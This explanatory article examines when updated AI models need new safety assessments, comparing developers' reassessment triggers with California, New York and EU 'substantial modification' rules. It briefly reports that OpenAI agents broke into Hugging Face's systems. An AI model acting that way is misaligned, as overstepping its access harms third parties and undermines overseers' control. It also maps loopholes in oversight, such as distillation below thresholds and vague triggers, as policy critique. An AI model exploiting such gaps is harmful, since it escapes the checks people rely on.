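# When an AI Model Update Requires a New Safety Assessment: Developers' Own Thresholds and Legal "Substantial Modification" Rules

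## What is a reassessment trigger, and what kinds of change can set it off?

Developers train an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the program gives useful answers. Before release, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their most capable models for severe risks, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or could break into computer networks without human direction. They usually publish a summary of the results in a document called a system card or model card. After release, developers train the model further, connect it to new tools or rewrite its standing instructions, often under the same product name. Eventually the published results describe an earlier version of the model than the one customers are using.

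A reassessment trigger is a condition that, once a change to a model meets it, requires the developer to test the model's risks again. Developers can set their own triggers in a safety framework, a published document on how they assess and handle severe risks. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have added rules about changed models. All of these rules have to separate changes that matter for risk, usually called material changes, from those that don't.

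The EU AI Act's term "substantial modification" is easy to confuse with "substantially modified" in California and New York law. The EU Act defines its term for AI systems, which are products built around a model, and the definition does not apply to general-purpose models themselves. The two states use their phrase for frontier models, meaning broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but neither state defined it.

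### How a released model changes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both define a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The weights are stored in a file that normally stays the same while people use the model. A developer can change the product by changing the weights or by changing something around them.

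Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as well-written answers to medical questions, so that the model becomes more likely to answer in that way. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Either method can make a model more polite or much better at something like programming, so knowing which method a developer used is not enough to tell which kind of change occurred.

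In distillation, a developer trains a second model, usually smaller and cheaper, to reproduce the answers of the first, which stays unchanged. The second model has its own weights and some of the first model's abilities. Whether to call it a new model or a version of the old one is partly a matter of naming.

The remaining kinds of change need no training. The developer can edit the system prompt, which is text placed ahead of every conversation ("you are a coding assistant; ask before deleting files"), and the edit can take effect within minutes. The developer can also give the model tools that let it search the web, run code or open a user's files. A model that could only describe the steps of a network intrusion may be able to attempt some of them once it can run code, even though its weights have not changed. Finally, the developer can allow more computation per answer, by letting the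 model work through a longer chain of reasoning or by running several attempts and keeping the best. This can raise performance on hard problems.

Changes to safeguards are harder to classify. Many safeguards are separate from the model, such as programs that screen requests and answers or checks on who may open an account. Loosening these does not make the model more capable, but it lets more people use the capabilities it already has. Developers build other safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests, and changing those means changing the weights.

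Whether a change involves training also matters legally. Under both state laws, the 10^26-operation threshold covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. An update that involves training can therefore turn a model into a frontier model, but a new system prompt cannot. For example, if the original run took 8 × 10^25 operations and later reinforcement learning took another 3 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold.

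| Change | New weights? | Adds to the training compute that the state laws count? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Distillation | Yes, in a second model | Unclear: neither text mentions it |
| New system prompt | No | No |
| New tools | No, unless the developer also trains the model to use them | Only for such training |
| More computation per answer | No | No |
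| Looser or tighter safeguards | Only if the developer retrains the model's refusals | Only for such retraining |

The "unclear" in the distillation row matters because, if only the smaller model's own training counts, a developer could distil a model far above the threshold into one below it. A single release may also combine several of these changes, such as a round of reinforcement learning, a longer reasoning allowance and a new tool. Finding out which change made the model more dangerous would then require testing them separately.

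### Why a developer cannot repeat every test at every change

A developer can run a fixed set of questions on a new version and have the scores within hours. Other tests take longer because they need people, such as specialists who spend days trying to get dangerous help from the model, volunteers who attempt a task with and without the model, and outside evaluators who need access and then time to write up their findings. These slower tests determine how long an assessment takes, and they tend to be the ones that come closest to the real risk.

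Suppose a full round of tests takes four weeks and a developer ships a change every week. If it ships each change before testing it, four rounds are always running at once, and by the time each round ends, the developer has shipped four newer versions. If it holds each version back until the tests are done, customers get every change four weeks late, including repairs to faulty safeguards. Testing every change in full therefore has drawbacks even for safety.

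The number of possible combinations makes this worse. One set of weights with three system prompts, four sets of tools and three levels of computation per answer gives 36 different products. Nobody tests all 36 in depth. Developers test the ones that seem most dangerous and argue that the others are no worse, which is reasonable as long as the argument is right.

A reassessment trigger is the rule a developer uses to decide which changes to a model require a new safety assessment. If the threshold is too low, testers spend time on updates that could not have mattered and have less time for those that could. If it is too high, a more dangerous model can be released based on old test results. Developers see the expense of unnecessary testing right away, but they may notice a missed assessment only after something has gone wrong, or never.

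A trigger also needs a baseline, the earlier version that each update is compared with, because the same threshold can give different results with different baselines. Suppose a developer promises new tests whenever some measure of the model has doubled, and each update raises that measure by 10 percent. (One measure that developers use is effective compute, which treats a better training algorithm as if it were extra computation.) If the developer compares each version with the one just before it, the increase is always 10 percent and new tests are never required. If it compares each version with the last one it fully tested, the eighth update requires new tests, because it brings the measure to 2.14 times the baseline.

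### New tests, a public report or a filing

When a change to a model meets certain conditions, the developer may have to run new tests, publish a report, or file one with an authority. These duties often arise together, but each can arise without the others. A disclosure trigger is a condition that obliges a developer to publish or file a report, whether or not anyone runs a new test.

Under the state laws, a duty to report need not involve testing. In both states, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists everything California requires in the report from a developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less: the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output,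 intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these is a test result, so such a developer could meet the disclosure requirement without having tested anything.

A large frontier developer, one with revenue above $500 million, must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. These are the assessments the developer carried out under its own safety framework, which both states require it to follow, so the duty to run the tests comes from the framework rather than the reporting rule. If the framework doesn't call for new tests after a particular update, the report can probably rely on older ones.

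The duty is narrowed further because both laws define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A developer can therefore modify a model heavily and use it internally for months before a transparency report is due.

Filings cover part of that gap. Large frontier developers in both states must send the authorities a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can set that other schedule by specifying it in writing, while in New York the office that receives the summaries must agree to it. New York's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Because the duty follows a schedule, it applies however much or little the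 model has changed. The summaries are exempt from the states' public-records laws.

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Developers who have signed its safety chapter also send their report on a model's safety, called a Model Report, first to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models.

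The state laws also use the word "material" for changes to documents, which have no bearing on whether a model needs new tests. A large developer that makes a material modification to its framework must publish the new text, with a justification, within 30 days. New York also requires large developers to renew a registration statement when there is a material change in the information on it, which is mostly names, addresses, owners and contacts.

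### Four questions about any trigger

Two rules with nearly the same wording can work very differently, depending on who holds the power at each step.

A legislature can set a numerical trigger for reassessment in law, a regulator can issue guidance, or the developer can write its own test. California and New York leave the test to large developers, who must describe in their frameworks how they determine when a model is "substantially modified enough" to require disclosure. This could change in New York, where *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.law, 2026) lets the new state office adopt regulations to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements.

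A legislature can write the criterion for reassessment and still leave the developer to apply it. Even a numerical threshold, such as 10^26 operations, depends on the developer's own count, because the developer has the training logs.

A developer that decides an update is material produces a document that outsiders can read and criticise, but it may produce nothing if it decides the update is not material. Decisions that an update is not material are therefore the hardest to check, though they need checking most. It helps if outsiders can at least examine the criterion. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has set up a research centre at Binghamton University that will work with the state office to review developers' frameworks, though this falls short of reviewing each decision made under them.

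The last question is who can overrule the developer, and when. An authority that can order new tests before a release has a different kind of power from a prosecutor who can seek a fine afterwards. A developer's own board could in principle order such tests, but it is not independent of the company.

### Which rules apply in December 2026

| Rule | Dates | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
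| Developers' own safety frameworks | Voluntary at first; California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow one since 1 January 2026 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement against model providers since 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | Yes, for developers who signed it |
| California, SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in effect since 1 January 2026 | Yes |
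| New York, RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025; final version signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Not yet |

According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), California's duty to publish a report on a substantially modified model is already in effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, gives New York's signing dates, and a note in the state's codified text, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), gives the same effective date of 1 January 2027. New York opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit a week later. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also starts at the beginning of 2027 and adds independent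 audits.

The federal government could still override the state rules. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, the White House proposed a national framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that would treat some state laws as preempted, meaning overridden by federal rules. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that none of these is a statute. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described the states as moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation.

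The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is the bill to watch. One section would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The duty to report on a modified model could plausibly count as risk transparency. Under Trahan's outline of 19 November, by contrast, the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place.

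## Which triggers have AI developers set for themselves?

California and New York require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, which predate both laws. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* it later counted twelve companies that had published one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

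All three companies originally planned to test again once the computation behind a model had grown by a fixed multiple. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test again after a fixed number of months. None of the three still uses a compute multiple to decide when to test. They now rely mostly on judgements about whether a model has become "significantly" or "materially" more capable.

### The numerical triggers of 2023 and 2024

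OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the trigger for a new assessment at a doubling of effective compute, Anthropic chose a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test at every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also aimed to test after every three months of further fine-tuning, regardless of how much compute it used.

Effective compute is the computation used to train a model multiplied by an estimate of how much more efficient the training method has become. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a developer uses three times as much computation and an algorithm that is three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold.

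The developer has to estimate the gain in efficiency because no log records it. It can do this by training small models with the old and new methods and comparing how much computation each method needs to reach the same score. If a new version used twice as much computation as the last fully tested version, the estimate determines whether the developer must run another round of tests.

| Estimated gain in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Twofold trigger (OpenAI, 2023) | Fourfold trigger (Anthropic, 2023) | Sixfold trigger (Google DeepMind, 2024) |
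|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | Test | No test | No test |
| 2 times | 2 × 2 = 4 | Test | Test | No test |
| 3 times | 2 × 3 = 6 | Test | Test | Test |

A developer could honestly reach any of the three estimates for the same model, depending on which score it picks. A new method might cut the computation needed for a given programming score by two thirds but reduce it much less for chemistry.

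The fourfold multiple also depended on a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer, meaning its tests should give a warning while a model still needed about six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous level. A model that came just short of triggering the warning could grow at most fourfold by the next round of tests, so it would still be below the dangerous level. But in a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. Without a known buffer, there was no particular reason to choose a multiple of four over three or six.

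In the same review, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, having used the extra days to improve the tests. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months of accumulated post-training enhancements (improvements made after the main training run). It explained that the three-month interval had led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing.

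Time limits would probably have triggered most rounds of testing before the compute thresholds did. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, it quadruples in 7.6 months and reaches six times its starting value in 9.8 months. At that pace, a developer would reach Anthropic's six-month limit before its fourfold threshold, and Google DeepMind's three-month limit well before its sixfold threshold. For both companies, the compute thresholds were therefore mainly a guard against sudden jumps.

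OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer includes the company's earlier trigger, a doubling of effective compute, and its list of key changes does not mention the removal. OpenAI wrote there that advances in reasoning can now "unlock new capabilities without as much training" as earlier methods needed. If so, compute multiples in general are less reliable triggers, because a model can become much more dangerous long before its effective compute has doubled, unless the developer's estimate of efficiency gains captures the advance.

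Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger in February 2026, when it rewrote its whole policy as version 3.0. Google DeepMind has replaced its sixfold rule with a check after each round of post-training.

### The triggers now in force

OpenAI has two documents. The Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to the most severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company meets the requirements of California law and the EU Code of Practice. The latest published version of the Preparedness Framework appears to be Version 2, from April 2025, though OpenAI has been rewriting it since August 2026.

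| Kind of trigger | Anthropic, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (15 April 2025) and Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiple | None | None | None |
| Elapsed time | A report on all public models every three to six months | A decision every six months on whether to update a model's report | No fixed interval for models |
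| Capability jump | A public model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | A "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover | New abilities or better performance that could undermine the case for accepting the risk |
| Change in deployment | Internal models with significantly greater risks; "noteworthy" changes to safeguards | A significant change that makes earlier reports inapplicable | High-risk internal use of a model that has reached a capability threshold |
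| Unexpected result | No separate trigger | Evidence that safeguards are failing; a serious incident | A model that reaches an "alert threshold"; findings from monitoring after release |

Anthropic's entries are mostly promises to publish an analysis, so they are triggers for disclosure more than for reassessment. The analysis would be hard to write without new tests, but Anthropic no longer promises a full round of testing at a set point.

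### When a model becomes more capable

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold in biology, for instance, could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. Once a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI writes an internal Safeguards Report on the protections it needs. OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. Each model it covers must go through automated tests, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, can also request slower tests by experts.

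OpenAI's list of examples includes every frontier model that it plans to release, but it includes incremental updates and distilled models only if they have "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". According to a footnote, models that OpenAI has distilled, fine-tuned or quantized (stored at lower numerical precision to run more cheaply) from a model below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

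The word "unexpectedly" is odd here because OpenAI can only be surprised by an increase it has measured, and it does not promise in the Preparedness Framework to measure every incremental update. An increase that OpenAI planned for would not be unexpected, however large, but it could still fall under the general rule about a plausible chance of reaching a threshold.

The general rule also has a gap. If a model is already at High and OpenAI has written the matching Safeguards Report, an update comes into scope only if it might reach Critical, and there is no threshold above Critical. Read literally, the rule would let a model at Critical become steadily better at hacking without a new assessment, unless OpenAI treated the update as a new frontier model, found the increase unexpected or changed how it deployed the model. This is a practical concern because, according to The Free Press Journal's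 *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity.

The newer document partly fills the gap. OpenAI says there that it may run "lighter-touch" evaluations at certain points, which may include the release of an updated model, to help it decide whether it needs further safeguards or an updated report. It has not committed to running them for each update.

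Of the three companies, Google DeepMind comes closest to a routine check. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it carries out a full assessment before first releasing a new frontier model outside Google, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. For each later version, it asks whether the model has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance", and whether it believes the increase could "materially undermine" its reasons for regarding the model's risks as acceptable. If both are true, it repeats the full assessment. Google calls such a change a "substantial modification", but defines the term differently from the EU AI Act.

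Google usually considers whether a model needs a new safety assessment after a round of post-training. It looks at the model's origin, size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks, and it may add quick versions of its tests for dangerous abilities. It compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so a series of small improvements can still add up to a material one.

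Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A version that has been through months of reinforcement learning can therefore still count as the old model. Google then applies the two-question test to it instead of the full assessment that a new model gets automatically.

In the one example in Google's glossary, a capability increase could undermine Google's reasons if the new version reaches a Critical Capability Level that the old one had not. Google thinks a model at one of these levels could contribute to severe harm. But Google uses the full assessment to find out whether a model has reached one, so if the example were the whole standard, Google would have to know the result before deciding to do the assessment. That decision therefore depends heavily on the quick tests, which are optional.

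Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has publicly analysed. These risks are help with chemical or biological weapons, automated research, and "high-stakes misalignment", in which an AI system with access to sensitive assets carries out sabotage. Unlike OpenAI's rule, this rule still applies to models above the highest threshold, because it doesn't refer to thresholds.

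Anthropic compares an updated model with the most capable model it has analysed. If an update makes a small, cheap model far better but leaves it slightly less capable than a large model the company has already analysed, the update does not require a separate analysis. That makes sense if both models have the same safeguards, but less sense if the small one has weaker ones. The baseline can also rise quickly, because a brief analysis in a system card raises it as much as a thorough one. If Anthropic publishes a brief analysis with every release, a new model requires more than that only if it is significantly better than the last one.

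Anthropic had used a similar trigger before the rewrite. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and said that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

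### Calendar triggers

Scheduled assessments cover updates that nobody judged significant. Anthropic's main schedule is for its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers certain internal models and all models that are public on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It must include evaluations and results for each model, though Anthropic expects to analyse similar models as a group if it can justify the grouping.

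A modified model can be in use for months before a Risk Report covers it. If Anthropic publishes one report 30 days after its coverage date and the next six months later, a model released the day after the first coverage date would first appear in a Risk Report about seven months after its release. Anthropic usually publishes a system card with a new model, which would give the public some information in the meantime, but an update without a system card could go that long without any published analysis.

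Every six months, OpenAI instead decides whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially changed" since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the terms of the EU Code. The first exception requires a judgement about whether a change is material, which a schedule could have avoided.

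Google DeepMind sets no fixed interval for reassessing a model, though it reviews its framework at least once a year. It promises "periodic" reviews of misalignment risk for models whose ability to evade oversight has reached one of its lower thresholds.

### New uses and surprising results

Of the three companies, OpenAI has the clearest rule for new tools and other changes in how people use a model. The Preparedness Framework covers any significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model if it makes earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing the weights and adding significant new features.

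Google runs its check after post-training, so a new tool or a rewritten system prompt would not normally trigger it. To cover part of this gap, Google DeepMind tries to test a model with the kinds of software and extra computation that people are likely to combine with it later. OpenAI does something similar and treats its results as a lower bound on what the model can do. How well this works depends on how well the testers predict what people will build.

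Anthropic's promises here concern safeguards. It says it will either keep protections as described in its Risk Reports or track and report "noteworthy" changes, generally in a later Risk Report. A loosened safeguard could therefore take effect months before the public hears of it. Anthropic also says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

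When Anthropic determines that a model used only by its own staff could pose risks of misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of every model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days run from the determination, so the model could be in use for longer than that before the analysis is due.

The triggers for surprising results are the least formal. OpenAI will review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. For models under the EU AI Act, it will update the Model Report if it has reason to think that something, such as a serious incident, has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting the risk. Google sets alert thresholds a little below its Critical Capability Levels, so that it gets a warning in case a model reaches one of those levels before the next full assessment. This margin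 is like Anthropic's old buffer, but Google doesn't give it a numerical size. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google studies how close it is to the level and draws up a response plan. If the risk is still acceptable and the level still distant, the plan may include updating the alert threshold.

OpenAI has added another kind of trigger since its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its employees, and again before public release. These reviews should catch new models earlier. OpenAI's description of the stages does not make clear whether an updated version of a model that is already public must go through them again.

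### Who interprets the undefined words

All three companies barely define the key terms in their triggers or don't define them at all. Google's glossary comes closest, but its definition is circular because it describes a "material" increase as one that could "materially undermine" the company's reasoning.

| Developer | Words that decide whether a change counts | Who applies them | Who can change the framework |
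|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "significantly more capable", "significantly exceed", "noteworthy" | The Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, rules on interpretation; the officer and the CEO approve Risk Reports | The CEO and the officer propose; the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | "plausible chance", "unexpectedly significant", "substantial increase", "no longer reasonably applicable" | The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases; the CEO or a delegate makes the final decisions | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; the CEO or a delegate decides |
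| Google DeepMind | "meaningful", "material", "materially undermine" | "The appropriate governance function" | "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" |

There is a reasonable case for loose wording, because a numerical trigger such as a fourfold increase is no use if it measures the wrong thing. When Anthropic dropped its predefined evaluations in 2024, it argued that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance.

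But the advantage of a number over these words is that a company can be shown to have missed it. Anthropic could report that it was three days late because its policy set a three-month deadline. An employee who thought the company had overlooked a "significantly more capable" model would have to argue about what "significantly" means with the officer whose job is to interpret it. Anthropic does let staff raise suspected breaches with others, including an executive who does not report to that officer.

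OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has limited independence. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports. But the group can settle an unclear case only if someone notices that it is unclear. If a product team is confident that an update is minor, the group may never hear of it. Employees can ask for a summary of test results and the group's recommendation, but there may be nothing to summarise for an update that OpenAI considered out of scope.

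At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. The trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report. If the officer judges that an update is not significantly more capable, Anthropic doesn't have to tell the board or the trust about it at the time, although the next Risk Report should cover it.

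Google describes legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalating disputes, but it does not say which committee would decide that an improvement was immaterial, or whether the people who built the model would sit on it. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, reasonably called the framework's new section on governance "thin" and noted that Google still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

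The companies can also change these triggers. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and version 3.3 changed the rule for analysing individual models between Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes each version by the day it takes effect, with a list of changes. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and OpenAI presents material changes to the board's safety committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary.

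OpenAI has taken longer to change its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it had only begun the rewrite when it disclosed in August 2026 that Astra might have reached that level. At the end of September it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

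## When is a model "substantially modified" under California and New York law?

The loose wording of developers' frameworks has legal consequences in California and New York. Both states require a new public report when a developer releases a substantially modified frontier model, and they leave large developers to explain in their frameworks what counts as a substantial modification. New York took its wording from California. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an archived copy of the full California law.

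### What sets off a new report

In California, a frontier developer must publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with," the deployment that requires it. New York has the same trigger and timing, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

A developer can publish the report at the same time as it releases the model, and no official has to read it first. Outsiders therefore have no guaranteed chance to spot inadequate testing before customers have the model.

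A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, for example by selling online access or publishing the weights for anyone to download. A limited release also counts, so a developer that gives an updated model to a few business partners before anyone else owes the report when those partners get access. Access given mainly for evaluation is exempt, so a developer might call an early preview an evaluation. That would be easier to defend if the testers were looking for faults than if they were paying to use the model for their ordinary work.

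A developer with revenue of $500 million or less doesn't have to describe in its report what it changed in the model. If it retrained the model to stop refusing dangerous chemistry questions, the new report could be identical to the old one except for the release date.

Large frontier developers must also summarise their risk assessments and any other steps they took under their frameworks, but even they don't have to explain how the new version differs from the old one. They can put the whole report in a system card, and they can redact whatever they need to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

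### A phrase without a definition

California's law defines twelve terms, but "substantially modified" is not one of them. New York's law doesn't define it either.

"Substantially modified" could refer to the size of the technical change, the gain in capability or the increase in risk, and these often differ. Retraining a model's refusals on a small set of examples is a minor technical change that adds no new capabilities, but users may then get help that the old version refused to give. Rebuilding a model to give the same answers at twice the speed is a much larger technical change, but it adds little risk.

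The law's stated purpose favours reading "substantially modified" in terms of risk. In its findings, the Legislature wrote that the state needs to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems. But the duty also applies to smaller developers, whose reports cover languages, types of output and intended uses but not risk. This suggests that the Legislature also wanted an accurate public description of each model. On that view, a sensible test would be whether the last report still describes the model correctly. Adding image output to a text-only model would then require a new report even if the model were no more dangerous.

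It is also unclear whether a model includes components other than its weights, such as a system prompt or a built-in search tool. The Legislature defined an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to produce outputs. These components could be part of such a system, so changing one could modify the model. But the definition of "deploy" mentions combining a frontier model "with other software", and the definition of catastrophic risk has an exception for some harm that a model causes in combination with other software. Both make more sense if the other software is outside the model. This reading is probably stronger for tools, but it would allow a developer to let a model run code on customers' computers without needing a new report.

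The Legislature also did not say which version a modification should be measured against. An "existing frontier model" might be the version customers were using just before the update or the last version that had a report. If it is the version just before the update, a series of small updates might never count as a substantial modification.

### Why the 10^26 count is a separate question

The law counts later training towards the 10^26 threshold, but only to decide whether a model is a frontier model. Once a model is above the threshold, further updates can't change its status as a frontier model.

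| Operations before the update | Operations added | Total | Is a new report due on release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^26 | Probably, because the update creates a new frontier model |
| 3 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | Only if the model is "substantially modified" |
| 3 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^22 | Just over 3 × 10^26 | Only if the model is "substantially modified" |

A model just below the threshold can therefore need its first report after a 4 percent increase in training compute, while a model well above it may not need a new one after an increase of a third. Retraining that uses 10^22 operations barely changes the total but could be enough to remove a model's refusals.

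The counting rule covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications". The word "other" implies that the Legislature regarded fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as material modifications, whatever their size. But a fine-tuned version is not necessarily "substantially modified", because courts usually presume that lawmakers who use different words mean different things, and requiring a report for every round of fine-tuning would be a far heavier duty than the rest of the law suggests.

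The count also limits who owes a report. A person is a frontier developer only if they use, or intend to use, enough computation in training the model to pass the threshold. A company that downloads someone else's frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computation would therefore owe no report, however much it changed the model. For New York, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

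The rule may also not cover a model that two companies train in turn. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and sells it to another, which adds 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 passes the threshold, but neither company has passed it alone, so neither seems to be a frontier developer under the rule's wording.

### The clause that gives large developers the question

California requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, its approach to "revisiting and updating the frontier AI framework". This includes any criteria that trigger updates and how the developer "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough" to require a transparency report. New York's amended act has the same requirement, according to Morrison Foerster.

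This is an odd place for it, because the rest of the item is about revising a document. A company's lawyers could describe in full how the framework changes and never mention how models change.

The statute also uses the word "determines", so a developer could comply by describing a procedure. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a post on a law-firm blog, makes the requirement sound stricter by summarising it as a duty to address "defining" when a model is modified enough. A framework stating that a safety committee considers each update case by case would arguably comply, though nobody outside the company could use it to predict whether a particular update would get a report.

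A prosecutor could probably argue that a model was substantially modified even if the change did not meet the developer's own criterion, but would have no statutory definition to rely on. The duty to publish is in a separate subdivision, which does not mention the developer's determination. It also applies to smaller frontier developers, who have no framework, so for them at least the phrase must have a meaning of its own. It would be strange if large developers could choose their own meaning for the same words. One argument for treating the developer's determination as final is that the Legislature asked for a method of deciding when reports are required and supplied no other.

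Smaller frontier developers must also publish a report on a substantially modified model, but they have no duty to explain how they interpret that phrase. A laboratory owned by a large company does not get this exemption, because the $500 million revenue test includes affiliates' revenue.

A large developer also has some reason to keep its definition of "substantially modified" vague. The law forbids it to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer promised a new report whenever a model's score on a hacking test rose by ten points, outsiders could show that it had broken the promise. They would find it much harder to prove that it had broken a promise to use judgement.

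A developer can also change its criterion. It has 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework, so it could loosen the criterion, release an updated model the next day without a report, and explain the change four weeks later.

### What developers' frameworks state

| Developer | Document | Criterion for "substantially modified" | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | A two-part test for "substantial modification" | The same test, which decides whether Google assesses the model again |
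| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | None | A rule for updating reports on models subject to the EU AI Act |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (December 2025 and June 2026) | None in either version | Optional smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model (June 2026) |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | None in Anthropic's announcement of it | Unclear from the announcement |

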